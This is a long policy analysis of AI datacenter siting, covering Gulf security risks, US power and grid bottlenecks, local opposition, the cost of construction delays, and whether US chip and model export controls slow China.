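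Cloud providers compare the price of land, power and construction when they choose where to build a datacenter, but they do not consider the cost of defending it. The American military may later have to supply the interceptors and crews, at taxpayers' expense.

A promise of American protection might deter an attack, but the record in the Gulf is poor. In 2019, a drone and missile attack stopped about half of Saudi Arabia's oil production. The United States blamed Iran and sent more troops and air defenses, but did not strike back. Under an executive order from October 2025, the United States regards an armed attack on Qatar's territory or critical infrastructure as a threat to its own security, but Iran attacked targets in Qatar a few months later. If the United States refused to defend the datacenters, however, adversaries would learn that they could destroy valuable American property without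 a direct response.

The commitment would be hardest to keep in a war over Taiwan. The American military would need its interceptors in the Pacific, while the datacenters in the Gulf would become more valuable because Taiwan might no longer be able to supply new chips. Iran or another adversary could choose that moment to attack.

Washington could reduce this problem by making hosts pay for the air defense of large campuses and by requiring companies to show that they could move essential work elsewhere. It could also announce that it would not go to war over commercial datacenters. That announcement would be believable for a site used to answer customers' questions and backed up in Europe, but much less so for one that held a large share of the computing power the United States needed to stay ahead of China.

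## Building in the United States instead

A company that builds in Texas instead of Abu Dhabi avoids most of these dangers, but it has to find a gigawatt of electricity. Aschenbrenner thought natural gas could provide the power and that only American rules stood in the way. The country has the gas, but developers lack a quick way to get electricity to a particular site.

### Demand and new connections

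US datacenters of all kinds had just over 47 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, according to the energy research firm BloombergNEF (BNEF). Utility Dive (2026) reports two BNEF forecasts for 2030. The first is 118 gigawatts, based on the projects that developers will probably finish. The second is 160 gigawatts, based on expected deliveries of AI chips. S&P expects more than 180 gigawatts.

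*Powering Intelligence 2026* (Wilson, Blanford and colleagues, 2026) projects that datacenters will use 9% to 17% of American electricity by 2030, up from 4% to 5% today. Its lowest scenario assumes that most projects now under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning will open by then, according to E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*.

The United States would have to add about 14 gigawatts a year to reach even BNEF's lower forecast. Datacenters have never connected more than 7.1 gigawatts to the grid in one year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (2026). BNEF calculates that if the grid kept up that pace until 2035, datacenters would be 19 gigawatts short, even with their own gas plants.

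The strain already shows in PJM, the grid that serves 13 states and includes Northern Virginia, the world's largest datacenter market. In July 2026, PJM held an auction to secure power for 2028 and 2029. The auction fell 6,831 megawatts short, about 4% of what PJM needed, even though PJM offered the highest price regulators allow, according to EconoTimes' *EIA Sees U.S. Electric-Power-Sector Generation* (2026). PJM said this meant thinner reserves and more risk, but not necessarily blackouts.

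Forecasters have underestimated how much developers can build. Datacenter capacity at the end of 2025 was 16% higher than BNEF had predicted. S&P Global (2026), which also counts cryptocurrency mining, had forecast 58 gigawatts of grid power for datacenters that year, and the actual figure was 64.4. The forecasts for 2030 could still be too high, because many proposed projects are speculative. Wade (2026) reports in *AI Power-Gear Spending in US Surging Up to $65 Billion* that developers have signed deals with utilities for projects totaling 183 gigawatts and are still looking for power for another 600 gigawatts' worth.

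### From an empty field to a working gigawatt

| Step | Time | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Usually months | Rezoning and objections from neighbors |
| Grid connection | Up to seven years in Northern Virginia | Studies, then new lines and substations |
| Gas turbines | About five years for an order placed in early 2025 | Full order books at three large manufacturers |
| Large transformers | Up to five years | Few American factories |
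| Permits | Months to years | Environmental reviews and local votes |
| Construction | One to two years | Shortages of skilled workers |

These steps overlap, so the slowest one sets the opening date. For example, a developer can order transformers while the utility is studying the connection, but it risks paying for equipment it can't use.

Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) explains why connections take so long. The grid operator first simulates the network at peak demand with the new project on it to find which lines and substations need upgrades. The developer sees the bill and decides whether to continue. A second study determines how the project will physically connect, the two sides sign an agreement, and the utility starts building. For power plants that signed in 2023, the median time from request to agreement was 34 months. Datacenters wait in a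 separate queue that works in much the same way.

Joining the queue costs little, so developers often request connections in several places for one project. They have withdrawn 72% of all power plant requests since 2000. Each withdrawal can change the calculations for the projects behind it, so the operator may have to repeat its studies.

Grid operators could connect datacenters sooner if the datacenters agreed to use less power at peak times. Grids need their full capacity for only a few hours a year, and in 2024, 42% of the main Texas grid's capacity sat unused half the time. S&P Global reports that an Nvidia system cut a datacenter's power consumption by 25% when the grid was strained, without interrupting critical work. An AI developer could pause research for an hour more easily than it could stop answering customers.

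The supply of transformers is harder to speed up. Imports met 71% of American demand for large transformers in 2023, and AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026) warns that new White House restrictions on foreign grid equipment could lengthen the wait. The restrictions are meant to make the grid less dependent on foreign suppliers, but they may be slowing another security policy, the effort to build AI datacenters in the United States.

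Estimates of how many projects will be late vary widely. The International Energy Agency thinks grid problems could delay about 20% of planned datacenters worldwide. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh expects 50% to 60% of American projects to miss the one-to-two-year schedules developers are counting on, according to Arshad (2026), in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*.

### Gas turbines beside the servers

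The main way around the queue is to generate power on site. When xAI's datacenter in Memphis opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid. The company brought in gas turbines with a capacity of 422 megawatts and ran the site partly on them for months while it waited for a better connection. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* notes that such portable generators cost far more to run than a large power plant, but xAI evidently thought the time saved was worth the extra cost.

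Brookings finds that American developers are adding on-site power faster than their peers in most other major economies. But this approach has several limits:

- A developer that wants large, efficient turbines joins the same order queue as the utilities. Smaller turbines and fuel cells arrive sooner but usually cost more per unit of power.
- The site needs a gas pipeline, which favors Texas and the Southeast.
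- Without the grid as a backup, the owner has to buy spare generators for when one fails.
- Turbines pollute the air. Residents and environmental groups in Memphis objected that xAI was running turbines without permits, and the county approved 15 of them only in July 2025.

On-site power could also run into supply limits if every datacenter developer tried it. The insurance broker Howden calculated that datacenters would need about 110 gigawatts of off-grid power by 2030 to keep their share of grid capacity at its 2025 level of 5%. Howden considers a buildout of that size unlikely. In early 2025, CSIS counted at most slightly more than 70 gigawatts of planned gas plants nationwide, for all customers. The United States built over 220 gigawatts of gas plants between 2001 and 2005, but the manufacturers would have to expand before it could build that fast again.

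### Federal land, permits and grid rules

Both recent administrations have tried to shorten the process. In January 2025, President Biden ordered the Departments of Defense and Energy to find federal sites that companies could lease for AI datacenters, provided they also supplied clean power. President Trump revoked that order in July and issued his own, which covers datacenters that add more than 100 megawatts of demand. It directs agencies to offer federal land and to exempt more projects from detailed environmental review. The Department of Energy chose four sites that month, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina.

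In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to write national rules for connecting users larger than 20 megawatts to the grid. Under Wright's proposal, datacenters that agreed to use less power when the grid was short would have their connection requests studied faster. States have traditionally controlled how customers connect, so national rules would probably face lawsuits. In December, FERC ordered the grid operator PJM to write clearer rules for datacenters that take power directly from a neighboring power plant.

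Congress may go further. On 19 November 2026, the Senate passed a bipartisan bill that would speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines, and make datacenters pay for their energy and for upgrades to the wider grid. The bill now goes to the House (Daly and Cooper 2026, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*).

These measures mainly help with federal permits and grid studies. They don't produce turbines or transformers, and a county board can still refuse to rezone a farm.

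### Local votes and electricity bills

On 3 November 2026, voters rejected datacenter development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Such measures mostly reach the ballot where opponents are already organized, so the results probably exaggerate the opposition, but national polls also show opposition. In polling by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, the share of Americans against new datacenters in their area rose from 49% to 61% in four months. A majority of Republicans and nearly 70% of Democrats were opposed.

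Some local governments have stopped construction altogether. In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, banned new datacenters for a year. According to Brookings, several counties have moratoria in force, and bills for statewide moratoria are advancing in some legislatures with support from both parties.

Electricity bills are a large part of the complaint. Researchers at Cornell University estimated that datacenters raised wholesale power prices by nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area in 2025 and by almost 17% around Dallas. Wholesale power makes up 30% to 50% of a household bill, so a 20% increase would add 6% to 10% to the bill if the utility passed it on in full. The researchers also tied $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs to datacenter growth on four grids, and datacenters paid only $3.12 billion of that.

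ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) disputes that datacenters inevitably raise bills. ITIF argues that if they did, similar datacenter growth would raise prices by similar amounts everywhere, and it does not. Local rules can make the problem worse. In PJM, datacenters pushed up prices partly because the queue to connect to the grid kept new supply out. PJM's electricity suppliers paid $14.7 billion in 2025 to secure enough future power, up from $2.2 billion a year earlier. Works in Progress estimates that the cost would have been 63% lower if PJM had connected 30% of the renewable projects that had been in its queue for five years or more.

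Developers can afford to offer residents much more than they have so far. In Kentucky, TeraWulf has offered $100 million in credits on residents' winter bills for a campus that could draw 1 gigawatt by 2029. The credits equal about 0.3% of the $35 billion cost of Amazon's comparable site in Indiana. Paying 50,000 residents $10,000 each would add less than 2% to that cost. Money will not satisfy people who object to the noise, the water use or AI itself, but companies could probably win over some communities by paying their full share of grid costs and offering residents a visible benefit.

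### Trump's threat to tax datacenters abroad

On 20 November 2026, President Trump urged communities to bargain with datacenter companies, saying "Make them pay you". He also threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build datacenters abroad, saying that otherwise "China will take all of them". He gave no details and said he had not yet told his officials. *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* (Stan, 2026) found no policy in the documents the White House released that day.

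The threat is stricter than the siting argument made by Aschenbrenner, who accepted datacenters in allied countries. Trump's one example was a company that wanted to build in Finland, a NATO member. Information Age's *Australian data centre builds face Trump tax threat* (2026) raised the same concern for Australia, one of the two countries that CNAS recommended as partners to relieve American energy bottlenecks.

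It also conflicts with the administration's own deals. Three days later, the Commerce Department agreed to authorize up to 200,000 chips for American-operated datacenters in Qatar. A tax could make those sites unattractive to American companies and leave more of the business to local operators.

Essaid's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026), written for an Abu Dhabi newspaper, suggests that uncertainty about American policy could give the Gulf's own technology companies an edge. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) instead describes a new risk to $153 billion of planned projects. Both could be right, since a local operator might gain customers while the region loses American investment. That would be a poor result for Washington, which has more power over an American company's datacenter in Abu Dhabi than over one that G42 runs alone.

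### Speed and cost in other countries

Datacenters can probably be built faster in the Gulf than in Northern Virginia, but the Gulf isn't clearly faster than Texas. Abu Dhabi's 5-gigawatt campus was announced in May 2025, and despite a war, its first 200 megawatts were still due about a year and a half later, in the last quarter of 2026. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, opened its first building about 15 months after construction began in 2024. Brookings ranks the US among the fastest countries in the world at getting power to datacenters. The Gulf's advantage may grow with larger projects, because its governments control the utilities and don't have to win local votes.

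Cheap electricity matters much less than speed. A 1-gigawatt campus running at full power uses about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so each extra cent per kilowatt-hour adds about $88 million to its annual bill. American industry pays about 8 cents on average and Saudi Arabia's industrial tariff has been about 5 cents, so paying the Saudi rate would save roughly $260 million a year. By the earlier estimate from Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a one-year delay would cost the owner of a campus this size about $5.5 billion, more than 20 years of those savings.

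Allied countries have cheap power or room to grow, but rarely both in one place:

- **Norway** has some of Europe's cheapest electricity in its far north. But a 1-gigawatt campus would use nearly 6% of the country's total production, and the first plan for OpenAI's Norwegian site, near Narvik, was for only 230 megawatts.
- **Canada** has plenty of gas and hydropower. In 2025, though, Alberta's grid operator limited new large connections to a total of 1,200 megawatts until 2028, so one such campus would take most of the allowance unless it brought its own power.
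- **Japan** is a reliable ally with many customers, but its industrial electricity costs roughly twice as much as America's. The campus would pay about $700 million a year extra.

A company could spread several smaller sites among these countries, which would suit inference better than one very large training run. Replacing a 5-gigawatt campus this way would be harder.

### Whether money can solve the power problem

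CSIS calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity, and wrote in early 2025 that large cloud companies could not get enough power for the chips they already had. ruima's *AI’s bottleneck is power* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said his company is short of power rather than GPUs. The heads of Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI have made similar statements. These executives know their own operations well, but they also benefit if governments make power easier to get.

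The opposing view is that power is mainly a matter of price. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* argues that shortages probably won't slow American construction dramatically or permanently, because developers have several ways to get electricity. They can also afford to pay a lot for it. Web Directions' *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a summary of an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, puts an AI developer's yearly cost for a gigawatt of computing at $10 billion to $13 billion. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would account for only 5% to 7% of that. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* cites an estimate of $3.5 billion for a gas plant that could run a 1-gigawatt site, less than the owner would lose from a one-year delay.

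The price argument works best for a single company, which can outbid others for turbines or move to Texas. It works less well for the whole industry, because paying more for a turbine this year mostly changes who gets it. Higher prices should bring more factories, but these take time; GE Vernova's expanded transformer plant in Louisiana will not reach full production until 2028. Power is therefore likely to limit the industry's growth over the next few years, even though a rich company can still get a gigawatt fairly quickly. BNEF expects the United States to host 64% of the world's AI chips in 2033, measured by power demand, so it does not foresee most of the industry leaving.

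### What a delay would cost

Suppose a company can open the 1-gigawatt campus in a hedging state now or in the United States one or two years later. On the earlier scale, where the American side has 100 units of compute and China has 15, the campus amounts to 3 to 5 units. The table uses 5 units and assumes that both sides' compute grows 2.6-fold a year.

| US–China compute ratio | Now | After one year | After two years |
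|---|---|---|---|
| Campus abroad, working for its American customers | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| American campus not yet open | 6.3 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Campus abroad, with China using all of it from the start | 4.8 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

The second year of delay matters less than the first because the campus would make up a smaller share of all compute by then.

A handover to China would do much more damage than a delay, but it might never happen. If we add up the losses at the start and after one, two and three years, a one-year delay is worth accepting only if the chance of an immediate handover is above about 10%. For a two-year delay, the threshold is about 14%. Both thresholds would be higher if the handover came later, when the campus mattered less. On this measure, the foreign site is better for someone who puts the chance at 2%. Someone who expects AI to decide the balance of power within a year might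 care more about avoiding the worst case than about the average.

If the host seized the chips but nobody could use them, or if Iran destroyed them, the ratio would be the same as if the campus had never opened. Refusing the foreign site for that reason would mean accepting a temporary loss of compute that is sure to happen in order to avoid one that might not. The owner has more at stake because it could lose its whole investment. For an uninsured owner of a $35 billion campus, a one-year delay costing $5.5 billion would be worth accepting if the chance of losing the whole campus were above about 16%.

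In the financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the cost of a delay does not rise in proportion to its length. Scaled up to this campus, their estimate for a three-month delay is about $1.8 billion, which lowers the owner's threshold to about 5%. The case for building in the Gulf is therefore much weaker for a company that can get a site in Texas with its own gas turbines than for one that would wait years for a grid connection in Virginia.

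One company's choice would hardly affect the American grid, since BNEF already counts more than 70 American projects of at least a gigawatt. But the planned Abu Dhabi campus and Humain's planned datacenters total about 11 gigawatts. If Washington blocked all of that and the developers built in the United States instead, the country would need about 15% more new datacenter power by 2030 than in BNEF's lower forecast, which already requires grid connections at twice the record pace.

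## What the restrictions have done to China and to America's partners

The United States loses time, money and goodwill by refusing foreign sites and limiting chip sales, so it matters whether the restrictions achieve their purpose. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical account, traces them to a wish to slow China's progress while American companies pushed ahead. The House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026), issued by two Republican committee chairmen after a classified briefing that April, credited controls on chips and chipmaking equipment with strengthening the American lead, but complained that China was getting around them. Outsiders can't check what the chairmen heard, but they can look at how many chips China makes, how badly its developers want more, and how good its models are.

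### Chinese chips in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026, almost twice as many as in 2025. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million, and they are much faster. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's output will be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950DT, does 8-bit arithmetic at about half the speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Its memory is about as fast as the H100's, so it should do relatively better at inference. The main limit on production is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Chinese companies have only begun to make in quantity. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 depends on four sources of memory:

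| Chip | Units | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type that Chinese factories can supply |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | HBM that Huawei stockpiled before the controls or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Newly smuggled HBM |

A third of the year's chips therefore need foreign memory that Huawei could not legally buy today, and its stockpile is running out. Epoch AI expects that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output that year.

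Huawei's earlier production is also a poor guide to what Chinese factories can make. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* cites an estimate that Huawei got around the controls to obtain 2.9 million Ascend processor dies, the silicon that does the computing, from TSMC in Taiwan. Huawei now relies more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip. TSMC takes about three months for comparable chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Other Chinese designers face the same limits. Cambricon aims to deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026, more than three times its 2025 output, but defective chips and scarce HBM could hold it back, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

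American policy has most clearly affected China's chip factories. Because China cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, SMIC fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. Epoch AI expects that gap to last until at least 2030. This is good evidence that controls on chipmaking equipment slow China down, but not that restrictions on datacenters in Abu Dhabi do.

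Huawei partly compensates for its weak chips by connecting more of them. It plans to ship systems with up to 8,192 chips this year, though it has not published the figures needed to judge how well they work together. Its software is a bigger problem. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Critics of the controls can argue that such failures teach Huawei what to fix, and that Chinese developers would have little reason to help it if they could buy Nvidia chips freely. Epoch AI takes this possibility seriously but finds that Huawei's software is still years behind.

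### What Chinese developers say about the shortage

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In a December 2025 paper, DeepSeek admitted that its V3.2 model contained less knowledge of the world than leading closed models because it had been trained with less computing power. Justin Lin, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a Beijing conference in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote enormous amounts to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at no more than 20%.

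Developers have reasons to exaggerate a shortage, since it excuses weak results and strengthens requests for government help, so prices are better evidence. An eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $850,000) in mainland China by the end of October 2026, roughly three times as much as a year earlier, according to a person quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. The H200 went on sale in 2024, and the price of an ageing chip would not normally triple. But Washington had been willing to license H200s for China since January, so American controls can't be the whole explanation.

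### Licensed H200s that Beijing would not let in

The January rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory that transfers less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a memory speed of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the seller to certify that exports to China will not delay any American customer's order, and that China will receive at most half as many units of a product as American customers do. An American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, and the seller must list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

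The easier review applies only to exports from the United States, so H200s made in Taiwan must first pass through the country, where the government collects a 25% tariff. It also applies only to buyers in China and Macau. A Chinese company that wants H200s for a site in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial, although Washington would have more leverage over chips there than over chips in Beijing.

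Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August under Chinese import licences. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the shipments had stopped but did not explain why (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)).

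Two days later, Representative Brian Mast published licensing records for Nvidia and AMD chips, using a power export law gives him as a committee chairman (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026)). The US government had approved sales of nearly 900,000 chips to China in six months. Some were for companies the Pentagon lists as allegedly backed by China's military, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

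If all of those chips were as fast as an H200, they would match Huawei's entire output for 2026. On the earlier scale of 100 units of compute for the American side and 15 for China, they would give China another 3 to 5 units and reduce the American lead from 6.7 times China's compute to between 5.6 and 5.0 times. A Chinese takeover of the 1-gigawatt campus would reduce the lead to between 5.4 and 4.75 times. Washington was therefore willing to let China buy nearly as much computing power as the American side might lose in the takeover that the siting argument is meant to prevent.

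Beijing blocked most of the H200 shipments. About 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong in early November, according to two people who spoke to Reuters, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that American licences allowed up to 100,000 chips per company, but that most of each allowance had to stay outside the mainland. In July, Chinese officials had reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers for training but should use Chinese chips for inference.

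The reported numbers are hard to reconcile. At an assumed $25,000 to $30,000 per chip, $2.4 billion in sales would be only 80,000 to 96,000 H200s, while 600,000 of them would cost at least $15 billion. Nvidia may not have counted the stored chips as sold, or the anonymous sources may have overestimated the stockpile.

Supporters of the sales, including Nvidia, had argued that selling the chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Beijing seems to have agreed and refused the chips for that reason. Supporters can reply that China might have stayed a willing customer if Washington had not spent three years showing that it could cut off supplies. This is probably partly true, but China had already made technological self-reliance a national priority in its 2016 five-year plan.

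Chinese companies found another way to buy from Nvidia. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules, worth over $35 billion at list price. If each card stays below a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, where the strictest controls begin, the order could total about 900,000 H100-equivalents, as much computing power as the licensed chips would have provided.

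### How far behind Chinese models are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best Chinese open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models in December. In October, Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that the gap between leading US and Chinese models has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three, and concludes that denying China compute does not preserve a lead.

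A gap measured in months can mean a large difference in ability. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarizes tests from July 2026 in which the British and American governments compared an earlier version, Kimi K3, with leading closed models. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in a browser component, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious kind of attack, while the best closed models did so about 20 times. In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary users would have seen a smaller difference.

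Even a gap of seven months is much shorter than China's shortage of compute would suggest. The United States has about 6.7 times as much compute, and the world's stock has been growing about 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, China has as much now as the United States had two years ago:

ln(6.7) / ln(2.6) ≈ 2 years

If model quality depended only on a country's total compute, Chinese models would be about two years behind. Something must be making up the difference, and most of the candidates say little about whether the controls work:

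- China has more American computing power than the controls were meant to allow. Smuggled chips may account for about a third of its compute, and its companies rent more abroad. A model trained on smuggled Nvidia chips is evidence of weak enforcement, and doesn't show how China would do without them.
- Distillation lets a developer follow closely with much less compute. Its distance from the leader then mostly reflects how long copying takes, and copying alone will not put it in front.
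- Better methods save compute, and a shortage gives developers a reason to look for them.
- Chips stay useful for years. The models of late 2026 come partly from hardware that Chinese companies bought before the rules tightened, and from Huawei chips with stockpiled foreign parts.

Comparing public models also understates the American lead if developers keep better ones to themselves. And a benchmark tests only one copy of a model, while a country with a seventh of the compute may have a model almost as good but be able to run far fewer copies of it. That would matter a great deal if AI takes over research, as Aschenbrenner expects.

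A large gap would be just as hard to interpret. American companies attracted $285.9 billion of private AI investment in 2025, so they would probably have bought more chips than their Chinese rivals under any export rules. Beijing's refusal of H200s also adds to China's chip shortage. In cybersecurity, Chinese developers may have put less effort into the skills the tests measure.

The effect on efficiency is one of the few researchers have tried to measure. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted how often programmers copied language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub to work on them. Around major American policy announcements, the rate rose by 0.143 copies per project per week for China-associated projects, or about one extra copy every seven weeks, compared with 0.012 for American projects. After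 the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also focused relatively more on methods that save computing power.

These findings support the view that restrictions pushed China towards cheap, open models that spread easily. They don't prove it, because ChatGPT came out less than two months after the October 2022 controls and set off a rush into language models everywhere. Comparing the two countries removes some of that effect, but Chinese programmers may have had other reasons to catch up quickly.

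Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes from such adaptation and from poor enforcement that chips were never a permanent chokepoint and that people will get around any single control. Supporters of the controls can accept this and still want them, since making a rival spend more and run fewer models has some value even if some chips get through. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes a related case for keeping the controls, citing DeepSeek researchers who found that the Ascend 910C performed only 60% as well as an H100.

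The next two years should be a better test of the controls, because Huawei's supply of foreign memory chips is running out, renting computing power abroad now requires a licence above a threshold, and Nvidia's lead in chip speed is growing. Chinese models should fall further behind by 2028 if the controls matter as much as their supporters believe. If the models are still three months behind even though far less American computing power reaches China, the case for the controls will be much weaker.

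### How many chips Huawei can sell abroad

Huawei makes too few chips to fill large orders from the Gulf and Southeast Asia without taking them from its Chinese customers, who already want more than it can produce. This weakens a common argument for supplying those regions, which is that Huawei will take any market America refuses. The 1-gigawatt campus alone would need about 900,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than Huawei will make in 2026. If Huawei exported a tenth of its output, it could offer about 88,000 H100-equivalents, roughly equal to the 35,000 Nvidia chips that G42 received permission to buy in November 2025.

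Huawei has made few known sales of AI chips abroad. The Middle East Institute mentions an AI datacenter that Huawei opened in Riyadh in 2023 and a Malaysian plan for 3,000 Huawei chips, which the government announced and then retracted. Those chips would equal about 0.2% of Huawei's production this year.

Scarcity may not be the only reason for this thin record. In May 2025, BIS warned that using Ascend chips could violate US export rules, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology. A Gulf company that hoped to buy from Nvidia would have hesitated to buy from Huawei as well.

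The institute, which wants Washington to supply the Gulf, agrees that China cannot yet equip gigawatt-scale sites abroad. It thinks the United States has a few years to tie the region to American technology. Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario partly supports that argument. If China expands memory production 18-fold by the end of 2030, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year and have plenty to export. That would be a reason to sell to the Gulf before then, but not a reason to drop conditions. While hosts have no alternative, Washington can ask for inspections and chip inventories that it might not get in 2030.

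Huawei is a more serious competitor for small customers. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the two offer the same memory speed per dollar, which is often what matters for inference. A ministry that wants to run a chatbot needs hundreds of chips rather than hundreds of thousands, and Huawei could supply many such projects.

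China can also gain influence without exporting chips, because a datacenter full of Nvidia hardware can run Chinese models such as Kimi or DeepSeek as easily as American ones. Jin and colleagues found that American and Chinese researchers work with Chinese open models at similar rates. Refusing to sell chips might even slow the spread of Chinese models by leaving countries with less hardware to run them on. Withholding American models, as Washington did in June 2026, speeds their spread.

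### Nineteen days without Fable and Mythos

On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Such a letter lets the department impose a requirement on a single company without publishing a rule. The requirement covered citizens of allied countries and foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were American, so it switched the models off for everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser call this the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips.

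The letter also departed from the earlier, looser reading of the rules on remote use of American software. On 26 June, the department granted exemptions for Mythos, the more restricted model, to Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners. Fable became available to foreign users again on 1 July, with stronger safeguards.

Washington reportedly acted because somebody had bypassed the safeguards, exposing the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. If so, there was a reasonable case for acting within hours. The interruption also lasted less than three weeks. Partners can reply that the government published no criteria, gave no notice and at first exempted nobody. Companies in allied countries had built Fable into their daily work, and it stopped in the middle of tasks. Most of their contracts offered no compensation.

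French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm* reports that European and Asian customers began looking for less erratic suppliers, and Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that some countries will choose Chinese AI. Neither gives figures for how many have switched. At the G7, governments tried to renegotiate a "trusted partners" scheme for access to leading models, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

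Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny access to it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, even though most of its governments were American allies. The comparison explains why promises from Washington may not be enough, but a national AI developer would be harder to sustain than Galileo. A navigation satellite does the same job for a decade or more, while the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, so the developer would need much more money each year to keep up.

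### National datacenters with American chips

Many governments want AI datacenters on their own territory so that nobody else can switch off their AI. American companies operate nearly half of datacenter capacity outside the United States, measured by investment, and American designers supply almost all of the chips. How much a local datacenter helps depends on what it runs and which supplier cuts it off.

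| What a country uses | Washington withdraws a model | Washington stops new chips | Beijing stops open-weight releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| American model on servers in the United States | Service stops | No effect | No effect |
| American model in a local datacenter | Service stops if the provider complies | Capacity falls behind | No effect |
| Chinese open-weight model on local Nvidia chips | No effect | Capacity falls behind | Old version keeps running |
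| Chinese open-weight model on local Huawei chips | No effect | Little effect | Old version keeps running |

A French company running Fable in a Paris datacenter would have been in the same position in June as one using it on servers in Virginia, because the licence requirement depended on who used the model. A company running an open-weight model on its own Nvidia chips would have been unaffected, but it would still need American permission, or at least tolerance, to replace those chips. Switching suppliers would rarely help, because of the foreign direct product rule.

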